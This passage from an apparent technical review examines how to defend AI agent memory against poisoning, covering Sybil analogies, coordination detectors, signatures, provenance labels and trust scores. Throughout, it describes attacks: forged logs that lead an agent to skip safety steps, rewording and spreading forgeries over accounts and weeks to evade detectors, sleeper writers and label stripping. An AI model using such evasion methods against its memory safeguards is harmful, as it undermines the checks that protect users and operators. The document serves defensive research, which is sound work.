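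Unlike ordinary outlier detection, FoolsGold treats excessive agreement as the warning sign. It also doesn't need to assume that most clients are honest. But it offers little protection against a single attacker, who has no accomplices to resemble, and attackers can try to make their updates look less alike. It could also penalise honest clients with nearly identical data. The hospital's genuine import logs would have the same problem because they follow one template.

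### Byzantine agreement and free identities

Computer scientists have studied how a group can reach agreement when some members behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Lamport, Shostak and Pease called this *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) and proved that, with ordinary unsigned messages, agreement among n participants with up to f faulty ones requires

n ≥ 3f + 1

The same bound applies when messages can be delayed indefinitely. A participant can't wait for more than n − f replies, because f participants may never answer. But the missing replies may come from honest participants who are slow, so up to f of the replies it receives could be false. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which must outnumber the false ones, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. Signatures relax the bound if messages arrive within a known time.

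The bound limits the number of faulty participants but provides no way to enforce that limit. If one attacker joins six honest participants under a single identity, one of the seven participants is faulty, which is well within the bound. With two identities, there are eight participants, and the bound requires at least seven. With three, there are nine, but the bound requires ten, so the guarantee no longer holds even though the attacker controls only one computer.

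Douceur makes the same point for any system that tolerates a fixed fraction φ of faulty identities. If each attacker can obtain g identities, the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of attackers. With φ equal to one third and the 20 identities from the earlier example, that is one participant in 60.

### Records, writers and outside sources

To apply any of this to agent memory, the designer has to decide what counts as an identity. There are three plausible choices:

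| Unit that gets a vote | How an attacker obtains more votes | What the operator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Store more entries | That the entry exists |
| Writer | Take over or register more accounts, tools or agents | Which account or tool wrote the entry |
| Outside source | Open more websites, email addresses or social media accounts | Often only the address or channel from which the text arrived |

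Records are the easiest to count and the worst choice. If the hospital counts records, one plugin can outvote every clerk by writing enough of them. In an earlier experiment that used the Sybil name for reworded passages, Lee and Kim also varied the passages rather than the people behind them.

Giving each writer one vote stops a single plugin from multiplying its votes, but it can discard real evidence. If a clerk has validated 50 files, the rule counts those 50 observations as one. The rule can also count the same evidence several times. If three certified clerks forward one email to the agent, the claim gets three votes from a single outside source.

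Outside sources come closest to what the Bayesian calculation requires, but they are also the hardest to identify, because two websites may have the same owner or take their facts from the same press release.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses the term "manufactured corroboration" for several untrusted items that fake a consensus. The preprint proposes a defence that does not depend on the number of records. Before the agent acts on an untrusted claim, the defence requires support from at least two independent trusted parties or a new authorisation from the user. An internal registry and a bank's confirmation would count, but two copies of a web page would not. The security proof assumes that the system labels the origin of each record correctly. It also assumes that the trusted parties are independent, so someone still has to establish that the bank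 did not get its information from the registry.

### How far the analogy holds

The hospital has one important advantage over a peer-to-peer network: it owns the memory. It can decide which people and programs may write records, give each an account and remove any that misbehave. Douceur's negative result concerns systems without such an authority, so it does not rule out the hospital having a reliable list of writers. Signatures can then show which writer stored a record.

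But the hospital can't certify the author of every email and web page that its agent reads. A browser tool may be a certified writer and still save text posted under hundreds of names, some of which may belong to the same person. For that text, the hospital is in much the same position as Douceur's participants. It could treat everything from the browser as one source, which would stop the false accounts in the HEARTBEAT experiment from counting separately, but then two reliable, unrelated websites would also count as one.

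Certification also has less effect when one identity can cast any number of votes. In a typical voting protocol, each identity votes once, so limiting identities also limits votes. A memory system that certifies writers but counts records has no protection against the FARMA attacker, who needs only one authorised plugin.

Limits such as one third normally apply to a known set of participants, but an agent compares only the records it retrieves. If it retrieves four, the Byzantine bound allows for one faulty record. Some peer-to-peer systems choose participants at random, which makes it hard for a small group of attackers to dominate a sample. In agent memory, the attacker can influence which records are retrieved, so a strict limit on each writer's share of the store would not guarantee a similar limit on its share of the retrieved records.

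The analogy is weakest on the question of truth. Computers that run the same calculation on the same input should get the same result, so a majority of working computers will normally be right. Byzantine agreement ensures that honest participants settle on the same value, but if they all start with the same false belief, they will agree on it. Honest records can also be wrong together. If the clinic stopped validating its files last week, dozens of older logs may describe the previous arrangement, and the one correct record may be the newest.

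*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* tested this limit by giving one admission rule a perfect record of which source had copied from which. The rule rejected every copied claim, true or false, however it was worded. When a second, independent source supported the claim, the rule admitted false claims in 95% of configurations and true ones in 90%. There were only 20 configurations of each kind, so the difference between the two rates means little. Independent agreement should make a claim more probable, but how much depends on how often the sources are right, which a record of copying does not show.

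## Detecting coordinated records

Outlier detection flags records that disagree with the rest, so forgeries that support one another can get past it. Because the forgeries have to agree to do this, a defender can look for unusual agreement instead. Three logs about the partner clinic, for example, are suspicious if they resemble one another far more than logs of separate imports normally do. FoolsGold uses the same idea in federated learning.

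Some recent detectors still look for records that don't fit with the rest. After an agent has done something harmful, *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the records responsible. It removes each retrieved record in turn, replays the task and measures how much less harmful the result is. It combines this measure with a second score, which is high for records that contradict similar ones. In tests against the MINJA attack, with 15% to 20% of the store forged, removing the top-ranked records cut the attack's success rate from between 50% and 83.3% to zero in five of six setups, and to 10% in the sixth.

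Tan and colleagues note that the replay score may weaken when several coordinated records support the harm. Two forged logs would both score zero if either alone were enough to cause the harm. The contradiction score may not help either if a forgery's closest neighbours are other forgeries.

A detector can look for coordination in the records' wording, their embeddings, or the metadata on who wrote them and when.

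### SENTINEL and the wording of forged logs

SENTINEL, the companion defence to FARMA in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, relies mainly on wording. It has five layers:

1. A keyword filter rejects records that contain words such as "skip" or "bypass".
2. A labelling step gives each record a taint value, a measure of distrust, according to its declared source. The value is 0 for the agent or the system, 0.4 for tools and other external sources, and 1 for unknown sources.
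3. A taint filter rejects records whose value exceeds a threshold.
4. A second screen looks for more suspicious phrases and computes a risk score from the taint value.
5. The Reasoning Guard scores any record that reads like the agent's own reasoning, even if it sits among ordinary facts.

FARMA's forgeries pass the first four layers because they avoid the listed words and falsely name the agent as their source. The Reasoning Guard then computes five signals, each between 0 and 1:

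- **Provenance anomaly:** the record reads like an internal decision log but comes from an external or unknown source.
- **Self-reference mismatch:** the record cites more earlier runs than the store contains.
- **Pattern density:** the record has unusually many phrases typical of forged logs.
- **Implausible claims:** the record describes a perfect history over a large number of runs.
- **Structure:** the record opens like one of the known forgery templates.

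The guard adds the signals with equal weights and rejects the record if

F = 0.2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) > 0.5

At least three signals therefore have to fire. According to the preprint, FARMA's first forgeries, the seeds, set off the last three. Pattern density starts at 0.5, for three matching phrases. With the other two signals at 1, F is then 0.5, which is not quite enough, so a seed is rejected only if it has at least four matching phrases.

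The self-reference check is the only signal that compares a record with the rest of the store. A log that cites 12 earlier runs looks suspicious if memory holds only five matching records. But FARMA's later entries cite the number of forgeries already in memory, so their counts should normally be correct. SENTINEL screens records as they are written, and the check can catch these later entries only if the other signals have already rejected the three seeds. The next entry then cites three runs that are missing from the store.

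SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate on health records from 100% to 0% on all three models (95% confidence interval up to 7.1%). On GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the success rate from 52% to 6% on question answering and from 48% to 0% on shopping. Removing the Reasoning Guard brought FARMA's success rate on health records back to 100%, whereas removing any other layer changed nothing. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 benign traces, 26 curated by hand and 300 captured from agents with clean memories.

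These results are less impressive than they look, because Karamchandani and colleagues derived the list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's own templates. They also report, without giving figures, that SENTINEL offered no significant protection in a preliminary test against a paraphrasing attacker who knew its patterns.

### What happened when attackers reworded the logs

Rahman and Kim measured the problem in August 2026 in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, a preprint without peer review. They built their own version of the Reasoning Guard and tested it against overt forgeries and against reworded ones that avoided its signals. The table gives the number of successful attacks:

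| Model | Overt, no defence | Overt, SENTINEL | Reworded, no defence | Reworded, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 295 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 294 of 300 | 297 of 300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 133 of 300 | 133 of 300 |

The reimplementation of SENTINEL stopped every overt forgery, so an error in it probably does not explain its failure on reworded ones. SENTINEL did not cause the lower rate on Llama, which was the same without a defence. The slightly higher rates with SENTINEL on the GPT models are probably due to chance, because the models' answers vary between runs.

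Rahman and Kim also tested how SENTINEL affects legitimate work. In these trials, the agent had actually carried out the safety step and logged it, so it could reasonably skip the step later. SENTINEL prevented 33% of these legitimate skips, and 50% in a smaller test on LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents.

The two tests used different logs, so this result does not contradict the finding of no false alarms in 326 traces. Rahman and Kim wrote genuine logs in three styles, and SENTINEL dropped the one that resembled a formal audit log. The 33% therefore mostly reflects their choice to make one style in three resemble an audit log. The pattern signal needs three of the listed phrases, and benign traces in the original test typically contained at most two.

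Neither figure predicts the rate at the hospital. SENTINEL might reject most of the agent's records if the hospital requires formal audit entries, but accept nearly all of them if the agent writes informal notes. Losing a skip does fairly little harm, since the agent only repeats a check. Losing the genuine log could matter more, because it might have competed with a forgery for a place in the context.

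A longer list of phrases would not solve the problem, because a sentence like "this source has passed validation" can appear in both true and forged logs, and a filter that checks only the sentence cannot distinguish them. Rahman and Kim's defence instead checks a separate log of what the agent did.

### Clusters in a whole document store

Paraphrases of a claim use different words but keep most of its meaning, so their embeddings still lie close together. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to search an entire document collection for attacks before anyone queries it.

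CleanBase first links each document to its most similar neighbours. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities on a sample of these links, then keeps only links whose similarity exceeds μ + zσ, where z sets how strict the filter is. It then flags every clique, a group of at least three documents that all link to one another. Without the filter, some benign documents were also densely connected, which caused many false alarms.

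On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, removing the flagged documents cut the success rate of an attack called PoisonedRAG from 97% to 6%. Attackers could largely evade some of these checks by using fewer or less similar documents, but their attacks then succeeded less often. The size of this drop depends on the system. In the controlled experiment described earlier, a single forged passage was often enough, and CleanBase would never flag one document by itself.

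Jin and colleagues found that wrongly removing benign documents did little harm because other documents contained the same information. That may not hold for an agent's memory. CleanBase, like a duplicate filter, could delete the hospital's near-identical import logs and keep a few forged logs whose wording varies more.

### CoordGuard on five retrieved records

CoordGuard, a method that Li, Guo and Xu propose in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, looks only at the passages retrieved for one query. It needs no examples of attacks and no access to the rest of the store. Let sᵢ be the cosine similarity between passage i and the query, and S[i,j] the similarity between passages i and j. CoordGuard gives each pair the weight

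W[i,j] = S[i,j] · min(sᵢ, sⱼ)

A pair gets a high weight only if the two passages resemble each other and both resemble the query. Two nearly identical passages unrelated to the query get a low weight because the minimum is small.

Suppose the hospital's agent retrieves three forged logs, A, B and C, and two genuine ones, D and E. Their similarities to the request are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. CoordGuard computes the ten weights, then subtracts their median and divides by their MAD, the measure of spread from the earlier worked example:

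Z[i,j] = (W[i,j] − median(W)) / MAD(W)

The median weight here is 0.54 and the MAD is 0.12.

| Pair | S | Lower similarity to request | W | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| A and C, B and C | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| A and D, B and D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| C and D | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| E and any other | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | −1.00 |

CoordGuard links every pair with Z above 1. This joins A, B and C into a connected component, and leaves D and E alone. If there are several components, it picks the one with the highest score,

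Φ = (mean similarity within the group) × (mean similarity to the query) × ln(1 + group size)

For A, B and C, the score is 0.867 × 0.867 × ln 4, or about 1.04.

The method has two modes. The always-filter mode removes the top-scoring component whenever one exists. The gated mode removes it only if its score exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets from the scores of benign queries. If the threshold is the 80th percentile of those scores, for example, about one benign query in five should trigger the filter.

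The median and MAD can break down here too if pairs of forgeries make up too large a share of all pairs. Three forgeries among five records form three of the ten pairs, but if the agent retrieved only A, B, C and D, they would form three of six. The median would rise to 0.62, the MAD would fall to 0.06, and the links from A and B to C would score exactly 1.0 and just miss the threshold. CoordGuard would then remove A and B but keep C. This could happen in practice because agents often retrieve only three to five records.

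### What CoordGuard gains and loses

The main results come from the same four runs of factual questions as the earlier occupancy figures, and attack success again covers only exposed questions. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the model answered correctly without an attack. The e5 and Contriever models provide the embeddings that CoordGuard compares.

| Setup | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
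|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Always filter, e5 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Always filter, Contriever | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| Gated, Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |

The always-filter mode cut attack success by about 41 percentage points with e5, but it lost more than two fifths of the correct answers. Without any documents, the model was right 15.5% of the time, so the filter removed most of the benefit of retrieval. It intervened on about 90% of benign queries, removing an average of about two and a half of the five passages each time.

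The gated mode looks like a better compromise for everyday use. Its loss of clean accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, but attacks still succeeded a third of the time.

The loss of clean accuracy from filtering also depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, the always-filter mode reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Li, Guo and Xu checked whether CoordGuard succeeds only because it removes so many passages. On questions where a component formed, removing the same number of passages at random left attack success at 46.9%, compared with 13.8% for CoordGuard. The exact scoring formula seems less important, since a simpler rule that chose among the components using only similarity to the query reduced attack success to 12.8%.

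Preventing the attacker's answer often does not restore the right one. Among questions where the attack had worked on the undefended model, always applying the filter led to the correct answer 21.0% of the time and to some other wrong answer 60.8% of the time. Replacing the filtered documents with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40.2%. In that test, however, the lower-ranked documents could not contain any attack passages, which is not guaranteed in an agent's memory.

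### One forgery and forgeries that try to look unrelated

CoordGuard removes only groups of two or more passages, so a single forgery is harder for it to catch. In the controlled experiment, attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time with one forgery, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. The rate for one forgery is still less than half the undefended rate of 48.4%. CoordGuard probably sometimes groups the forgery with a genuine passage on the same subject and removes both.

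The preprint also tests attackers who try to hide the coordination. When a generator made the forgeries less alike, attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time with CoordGuard on. In another test, the attacker chose among candidate passages to lower CoordGuard's score, and success rose from 18.0% to 21.9%. When the attacker also used the model's response to choose passages, success rose from 59% to 74% without the defence, but only to about 23% with it.

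In the last two tests, the attacker faces a conflict because a forged passage has to resemble the query to enter the context, and forgeries that all resemble the query tend to resemble one another. However, none of the tests included an attack optimised directly against the complete defended system.

In a further test, the three passages supported the same false answer with different, unrelated arguments. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 67.8% of the time, up from 55.8%, but against CoordGuard it succeeded only 14.4% of the time. Every passage still asserted the attacker's answer, so the result is weak evidence of how CoordGuard would handle a split argument, where no single record contains the harmful conclusion and the fragments make sense only together.

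### MemShield and shared metadata

Coordinated records may also have suspicious metadata. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, which they presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, compare the writer, time and context tag (such as a session name) of each retrieved record. They compute three features:

- burst = pairs of records written within a set time of each other / all pairs
- writer overlap = 1 − (distinct writers / records)
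- context overlap = records with the most common context tag / records

In one example of MemShield's scoring, an agent retrieves four records. One writer stored three of them within four seconds in the same session. The fourth came from another writer and is dated more than a year earlier. Three of the six pairs are close in time, so the burst feature is 0.5. The writer overlap is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and the context overlap is 3/4 = 0.75. A logistic formula combines these features into a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch without reading the records' text.

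If the metadata score is below the threshold, a language model separately estimates the probability that each record is malicious. MemShield flags the batch if the highest probability exceeds a second threshold.

The tests covered all 48 combinations of four models, three retrievers and four datasets. Average recall, the share of poisoned batches caught, was 99% for the metadata check alone and 38% for the judge alone. Using both also gave 99%, so the judge added little recall.

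This recall figure applies to a narrow kind of attack. Deshmukh and colleagues define coordinated poisoning as at least two forged records that share writers, arrive in a burst and reuse a context tag. The metadata check measures these same three features, so it should do well on attacks that fit the definition.

The MemShield paper also reports that MemShield needs 67.8% fewer calls to the judge than judging every record. That saving depends heavily on the mix of poisoned and clean batches in the test data. The published algorithm sends every batch to the judge unless the metadata check flags it, so most clean batches still go to the judge. Each combination had 60 poisoned batches and 30 clean ones. If the metadata check flags 99% of the poisoned batches and 5% of the clean ones, about 61 of the 90 never reach the judge, a saving of 68%. In ordinary use, where almost all batches are clean,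 the saving would be closer to 5%.

### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

MemShield sets the judge's threshold with conformal calibration, which uses clean examples and does not assume how their scores are distributed. It requires only exchangeability, which roughly means that a new clean batch comes from the same kind of data as the examples.

Suppose the operator has scores for N = 30 clean batches. A new clean batch is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 31 scores (leaving aside ties). If the threshold is the 29th lowest of the original 30, the new batch exceeds it only when it is one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/31, or about 6.5%. For a target false-alarm rate α, the general bound is

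P(false alarm) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

With α = 0.05 and N = 30 clean batches, the bound is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 8.2%. The second term shrinks as the number of clean batches grows, so with 200 the bound would be about 5.5%.

The bound covers only false alarms, so a judge that never flags anything satisfies it. With the Mistral model, the judge came close to this. It gave even clean records probabilities near 1, so the calibrated threshold rose to 1.0 and recall was zero.

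The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and clean batches, so the 8.2% figure may not hold for a particular hospital or kind of request. The guarantee may fail if the hospital introduces a new type of record after calibration.

The theorem also applies only to the judge, not to all of MemShield. The metadata check has a separate threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, which should add up to about 5 percentage points of false alarms. In the workshop abstract, Deshmukh and Das place the combined system within the 8.2% bound, but the later slides give an average false-alarm rate of 9.6%. The rate was above 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations, though some of this spread is probably noise because each combination had only 30 clean batches.

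### Spreading the records over accounts and weeks

An attacker who knows about MemShield can change the metadata to evade it. Recall fell to 73% when the forgeries came from different writers, to 87% when the attacker spread out their timestamps, and to 47% when the attacker evaded all three features together. Recall was also 73% when a batch contained only two forgeries.

The time window is particularly easy to evade. Deshmukh and colleagues found stable results for windows between 15 minutes and 6 hours, but an attacker can evade all of them by storing one record a week. A window of several weeks would catch those records, but it would also make most of the hospital's routine logs look like a burst.

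The slides treat an attack that evades all three features as equivalent to a single-record attack, which is outside MemShield's scope. The equivalence holds only for the metadata, because forgeries from four accounts, written over four weeks, can still make the same claim and fill all four places in the agent's context.

An attacker may find it harder to use different writers, depending on who can write to memory. If members of the public share the agent's memory, new accounts may take almost no effort to create. But a FARMA attacker who controls one hospital plugin would need to compromise another account or tool. This protection works only if the memory system itself records each record's writer and time. SENTINEL's provenance layer failed partly because it accepted the source that each record declared.

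### Honest records of one event

All these detectors have trouble when genuine records agree. CoordGuard, for example, lowered accuracy on some ordinary factual questions. In 80% of those cases, the answer came from a single source, and CoordGuard removed the group of passages that supported it. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1% of the cases, so deleting copies first would hardly help. Lee and Kim used a different kind of embedding filter and also had to accept more false alarms on genuine same-topic passages to catch more reworded forgeries.

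A better threshold has limited benefit if the scores of attacked and benign queries overlap. Across seven embedding models, an attacked query had a higher CoordGuard score than a benign one in 66% to 74% of random pairings, where 50% would be chance. With a conformal gate calibrated on 500 benign queries, the filter intervened on 51% of attacked queries and about 10% of benign ones. If one query in a thousand were attacked, only about one intervention in 190 would be on an attacked query.

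Accuracy tests can miss some of these errors. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four memory defences on long conversations that contained no attacks. One defence used a language model to judge each retrieved memory separately and dropped those the model rated untrustworthy. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but because each question drew on ten memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, only two had content that justified dropping them. Yet accuracy changed by only +0.6 points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8). This defence does not look for coordination, but the result suggests that studies of coordination detectors should also report how many genuine records the detectors withhold.

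MemShield could raise similar false alarms at the hospital. Suppose the agent imports four files in one morning session and logs each import itself. If all four logs fall within the time window, the burst is 1, the writer overlap is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and the context overlap is 1. Each value is higher than in the poisoned example above, although every log is genuine. Calibrating on the hospital's own records would raise the threshold and prevent many of these false alarms, but it would also let more forgeries through.

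Suppose a hospital clinic's validation system fails one morning, and five clerks each store a warning about it within an hour. The warnings have similar wording and embeddings. A patient attacker could make five forged warnings look less coordinated than these. To tell the real warnings from the forged ones, the hospital would need to know how each clerk found out about the failure.

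## Tracing records to independent sources

Suppose the hospital looks into the five warnings about the failed validation system and finds that each came from a different clerk's account. Three of the clerks had only forwarded a message from the fourth, who had read a status page. The fifth had read the same page. All five records therefore trace back to one source, the status page, which could be wrong.

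Provenance can show who wrote a record, what the record came from, and whether its sources are independent. A system may track one of these well without tracking the others. Even knowing all three would not establish that the record is true, because independent sources can also be wrong.

### What a signature shows

*SMSR*, a single-author preprint, starts with the writer. Whenever a record passes through the normal write path, a trusted server attaches a tag:

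tag = HMAC(K, content | session | time)

An HMAC is a short code, or tag, computed from a text and a secret key. The server can check a tag with the key, and someone without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid one. When the agent retrieves records, the system drops any without a valid tag.

Signing records stops an attacker who writes straight to the database. In 15 scenarios about company policy, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, such attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without a defence and never with signatures. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the model never sees the unsigned records.

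An attacker who uses the normal write path gets a valid tag. In those tests, signing alone left the success rate at 93% to 100%. A compromised but authorised plugin, which FARMA assumes, sends its forged log to the same server that receives genuine logs, and the server signs both. A stronger signature algorithm wouldn't help, because the check confirms that the log went through the server and hasn't changed since, which is true of the forgery too.

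The agent can also be the authorised writer. In one test, the attacker sent only ordinary queries, and the agent itself stored the false claim through the signed path. The claim was among the records retrieved for the victim in all 150 trials, and without a defence it led to the attacker's answer in 65.3% of them.

SMSR's tag identifies a session rather than a writer, since one server key signs everything. The hospital would therefore need a reliable log of who ran each session. Giving each writer a separate key would make it easier to find and delete everything a compromised plugin had written.

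The preprint also claims to prove that no filter based only on a record's content can guarantee protection, and concludes that records must be signed when they are written. The proof constructs a fluent false text similar enough to the query to pass any similarity threshold. That is a good reason to distrust similarity filters, but it doesn't cover every content-based filter. A filter that rejects every record is a trivial counterexample.

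### Voting over random subsets

SMSR adds a vote to deal with authorised attackers. It retrieves the m signed records closest to the query, draws k of them at random and has the agent answer from those k alone. It does this several times. A language model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and SMSR adopts the most common label.

If t of the m candidates are forged, the chance that one random draw contains no forgery is

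p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tests used m = 20, k = 5 and five draws. With one forgery, p is 15/20 = 0.75, so each draw includes the forgery with probability 0.25. The certificate makes the pessimistic assumption that a draw with any forgery in it always gives the attacker's answer. The attacker then wins if at least three of the five draws include the forgery, which has probability

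10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 10.4%

The table compares this bound with the attack success rates in 450 trials per setting. In the smaller store, the agent drew from only ten genuine records and the forgeries.

| Forged candidates | Bound, 20 candidates | Observed | Bound, 10 genuine plus forged | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | Not tested | 81.2% | 80.0% |
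| 3 | 68.4% | Not tested | 94.5% | 92.7% |

In practice, the certificate tolerates one forged record among 20. Keeping the bound at 10% or less requires 21 candidates for one forgery, 39 for two and 57 for three. With 20 candidates, FARMA's three seeds would raise the bound to 68.4%, and 13 forgeries would raise it to almost 100%. The certificate counts records, so three paraphrases from one plugin count the same as three forgeries from unrelated attackers.

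The random draw does remove one advantage that attackers have in ordinary retrieval. Once a forgery is among the candidates, ranking first helps it no more than ranking twentieth. However, the agent sees a random selection of relevant records instead of the best ones. Accuracy on harmless queries fell from 90% to 85%, and each query took ten model calls instead of one. The defence cut the success rate of the query-only attack from 65.3% to 5.3%. Against a single planted forgery, a consensus check modelled on A-MemGuard did at least as well, with an attack success rate of 3.8% compared with 8.0% for SMSR, but it has no certificate.

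The certificate also has a gap. Its proof assumes that the attacker needs three of the five answers, but with three possible labels the answers can split 2–2–1, which lets two malicious answers tie for first place. The published algorithm does not specify how to break ties. If ties went to the attacker, the bound for one forgery among 20 would rise from 10.4% to 36.7%. Paraphrased forgeries in the small store succeeded slightly more often than the bound allows, at 43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2% for one, two and three forgeries. Either chance or ties could explain each excess. Returning no answer after a tie would close the gap.

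The labelling step is harder to carry over to a real system. Each test scenario came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, which a hospital would not have. If a model could recognise the malicious answer without being given either, the system could reject that answer without a vote. A more realistic version would just group answers that mean the same thing and return the answer from the largest group.

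### How a summary loses its sources

Suppose the agent reads an email claiming that the partner clinic validates its own files, and later condenses the session into memory. The new record reads "Partner clinic validates files before sending". It has new wording and a new date, and it doesn't mention the email. The agent is now the writer, and its signature on the record is genuine. If three emails from one sender made the same claim, the agent might write that several messages confirm it, and a later reader couldn't tell that they all came from one sender.

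In the preprint *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) staged this kind of loss in a scripted test. In one session, the agent retrieved an outside vendor's document and saved a summary under the user's key. In the next session, it retrieved only the summary. A system that checked only signatures treated the summary as trusted, had no recorded parent for it, and let the agent send an email based on it.

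Having agents list their sources is an obvious remedy but an unreliable one. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, agents were told to name any shared belief that a new claim relied on. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B named none for any of their 78 claims in the main scenarios. Some of those claims may not have relied on a shared belief, but across the four models, the share of stored false beliefs that agents named as the basis for a later claim ranged from 1% to 82%. A range that wide probably depends a lot on how readily each model reports its sources.

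### Labels that pass from parent to child

MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system, tracks each record's parents automatically. By default, every record the agent has just retrieved becomes a possible parent of the next record it writes. Each writer signs its records with a separate key, and the signature covers the record's text, trust label and list of parents. An append-only log makes later changes, including deletions, detectable.

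The trust label is a number from 0 to 3, where 0 means trusted and 3 means that the content came from outside. Each link from a parent p to a child c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the child. The child gets the worst label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

label(c) = max of label(p) over parents with w(p, c) > τ

Suppose the agent writes its summary after reading the clinic's email (label 3, weight 0.9) and a hospital policy (label 0, weight 0.5). Both weights exceed the threshold τ = 0.3, so both parents count and the summary gets label 3. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists through any number of summaries as long as every link on the path has a weight above the threshold. A gate then checks the label to determine whether the record may justify a sensitive action.

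This rule takes a maximum over a record's parents instead of counting votes, so it is well suited to mutually corroborating forgeries. A record with one untrusted parent is untrusted even if its ten other parents are trusted, and ten forged records that agree are no more trusted than one.

MemLineage's weak point is how it sets the weights. It can give weight 1 to everything in the agent's context, use a second language model to estimate each parent's influence, or read the influence from the agent model's attention, which requires access to the model's internals. Giving everything weight 1 is simplest and keeps every label, but it also marks records unrelated to the untrusted text. An agent that reads email all day would soon have few trusted records left.

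With estimated weights, labels can disappear. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that becomes less confident with each summary, so that successive links have weights

0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

With τ = 0.3, the outside label survives four summaries and is lost at the fifth. When no parent exceeds the threshold, the default label is "trusted", so the attacker's claim gets the best label in the system. This default is permissive for security purposes, although Ouyang and Hou describe it as conservative.

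An attacker can also try to remove the untrusted label deliberately. In scripted tests, the label disappeared when the agent wrote a record without listing any parents, and when trusted parents diluted the untrusted parent's weight to 0.20. A stricter mode refuses sensitive actions based on a record with no parents. It blocked the first attack but also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the agent acted on a reminder the user had written directly.

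Ouyang and Hou's main tests of MemLineage used three kinds of scripted attack, with fixed attacker and agent behaviour. Signatures alone stopped one kind, and the full system stopped all three. These results show that the system works as designed, but they don't measure how often it would work. In a small test with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (11% to 47% without a defence, 0% to 16% with MemLineage).

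MemLineage also does not determine whether records are independent. Its parent lists would let a system detect that five warnings descend from one message, but only if the message and all the links are in memory. If the five clerks typed their warnings by hand, the records would have no parents.

### Trust scores and an attacker who waits

A different response to compromised writers is to watch how they behave. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, a single-author preprint, gives each agent that writes to memory a trust score:

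trust = α / (α + β)

Good behaviour raises α and bad behaviour raises β. Every agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a score of 0.67. An agent loses the right to write or delete if its score falls below 0.3. In a simulation with 200 operations per agent, honest agents ended near 0.95 and an agent that injected false records from the start ended at 0.05.

The simulation also included a sleeper, an agent that behaves well until others trust it. After 100 normal operations its score was 0.90, and after 100 injections it was 0.25. Bhardwaj counts this as a successful detection because the final score is below the cut-off, but doesn't report how many false records the store accepted before the score fell below it.

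The published scores imply, roughly, that α was about 9.2 when the sleeper switched and that β then rose from 1 to about 27.8. The score drops below 0.3 once β passes 21.5, which would take about 77 injections if each counted equally. After 13 injections, the number of forgeries in the earlier FARMA example, the sleeper's score would still be about 0.67, the same as a newcomer's.

Another part of the preprint describes a different rule, in which agents start with a score of 1.0 and each write that contradicts existing memory subtracts 0.02/(1 + 0.01n), where n is the number of earlier signals about that agent. If the score cannot exceed 1, the sleeper would need about 84 such writes to fall below the cut-off. Under either rule, the block comes much too late to stop an attack that needs only a handful of records.

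The score also depends on the system detecting bad behaviour. The warning signs are contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts, so forgeries that agree with one another and arrive slowly might trigger very few of them. Once forgeries dominate a topic, the system could penalise an honest agent for storing a true record that contradicts them.

An attacker whose agent is blocked can try to register another, whose trust score starts well above the cut-off. Sybil attacks exploit the same weakness, that new identities are easy to create. The blocked agent's existing records stay in memory, and trust scores do not affect their ranking in searches. Each record carries the name of the agent that wrote it, so an operator who learns of the attack can find all of that agent's records.

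### Deciding which claims to share

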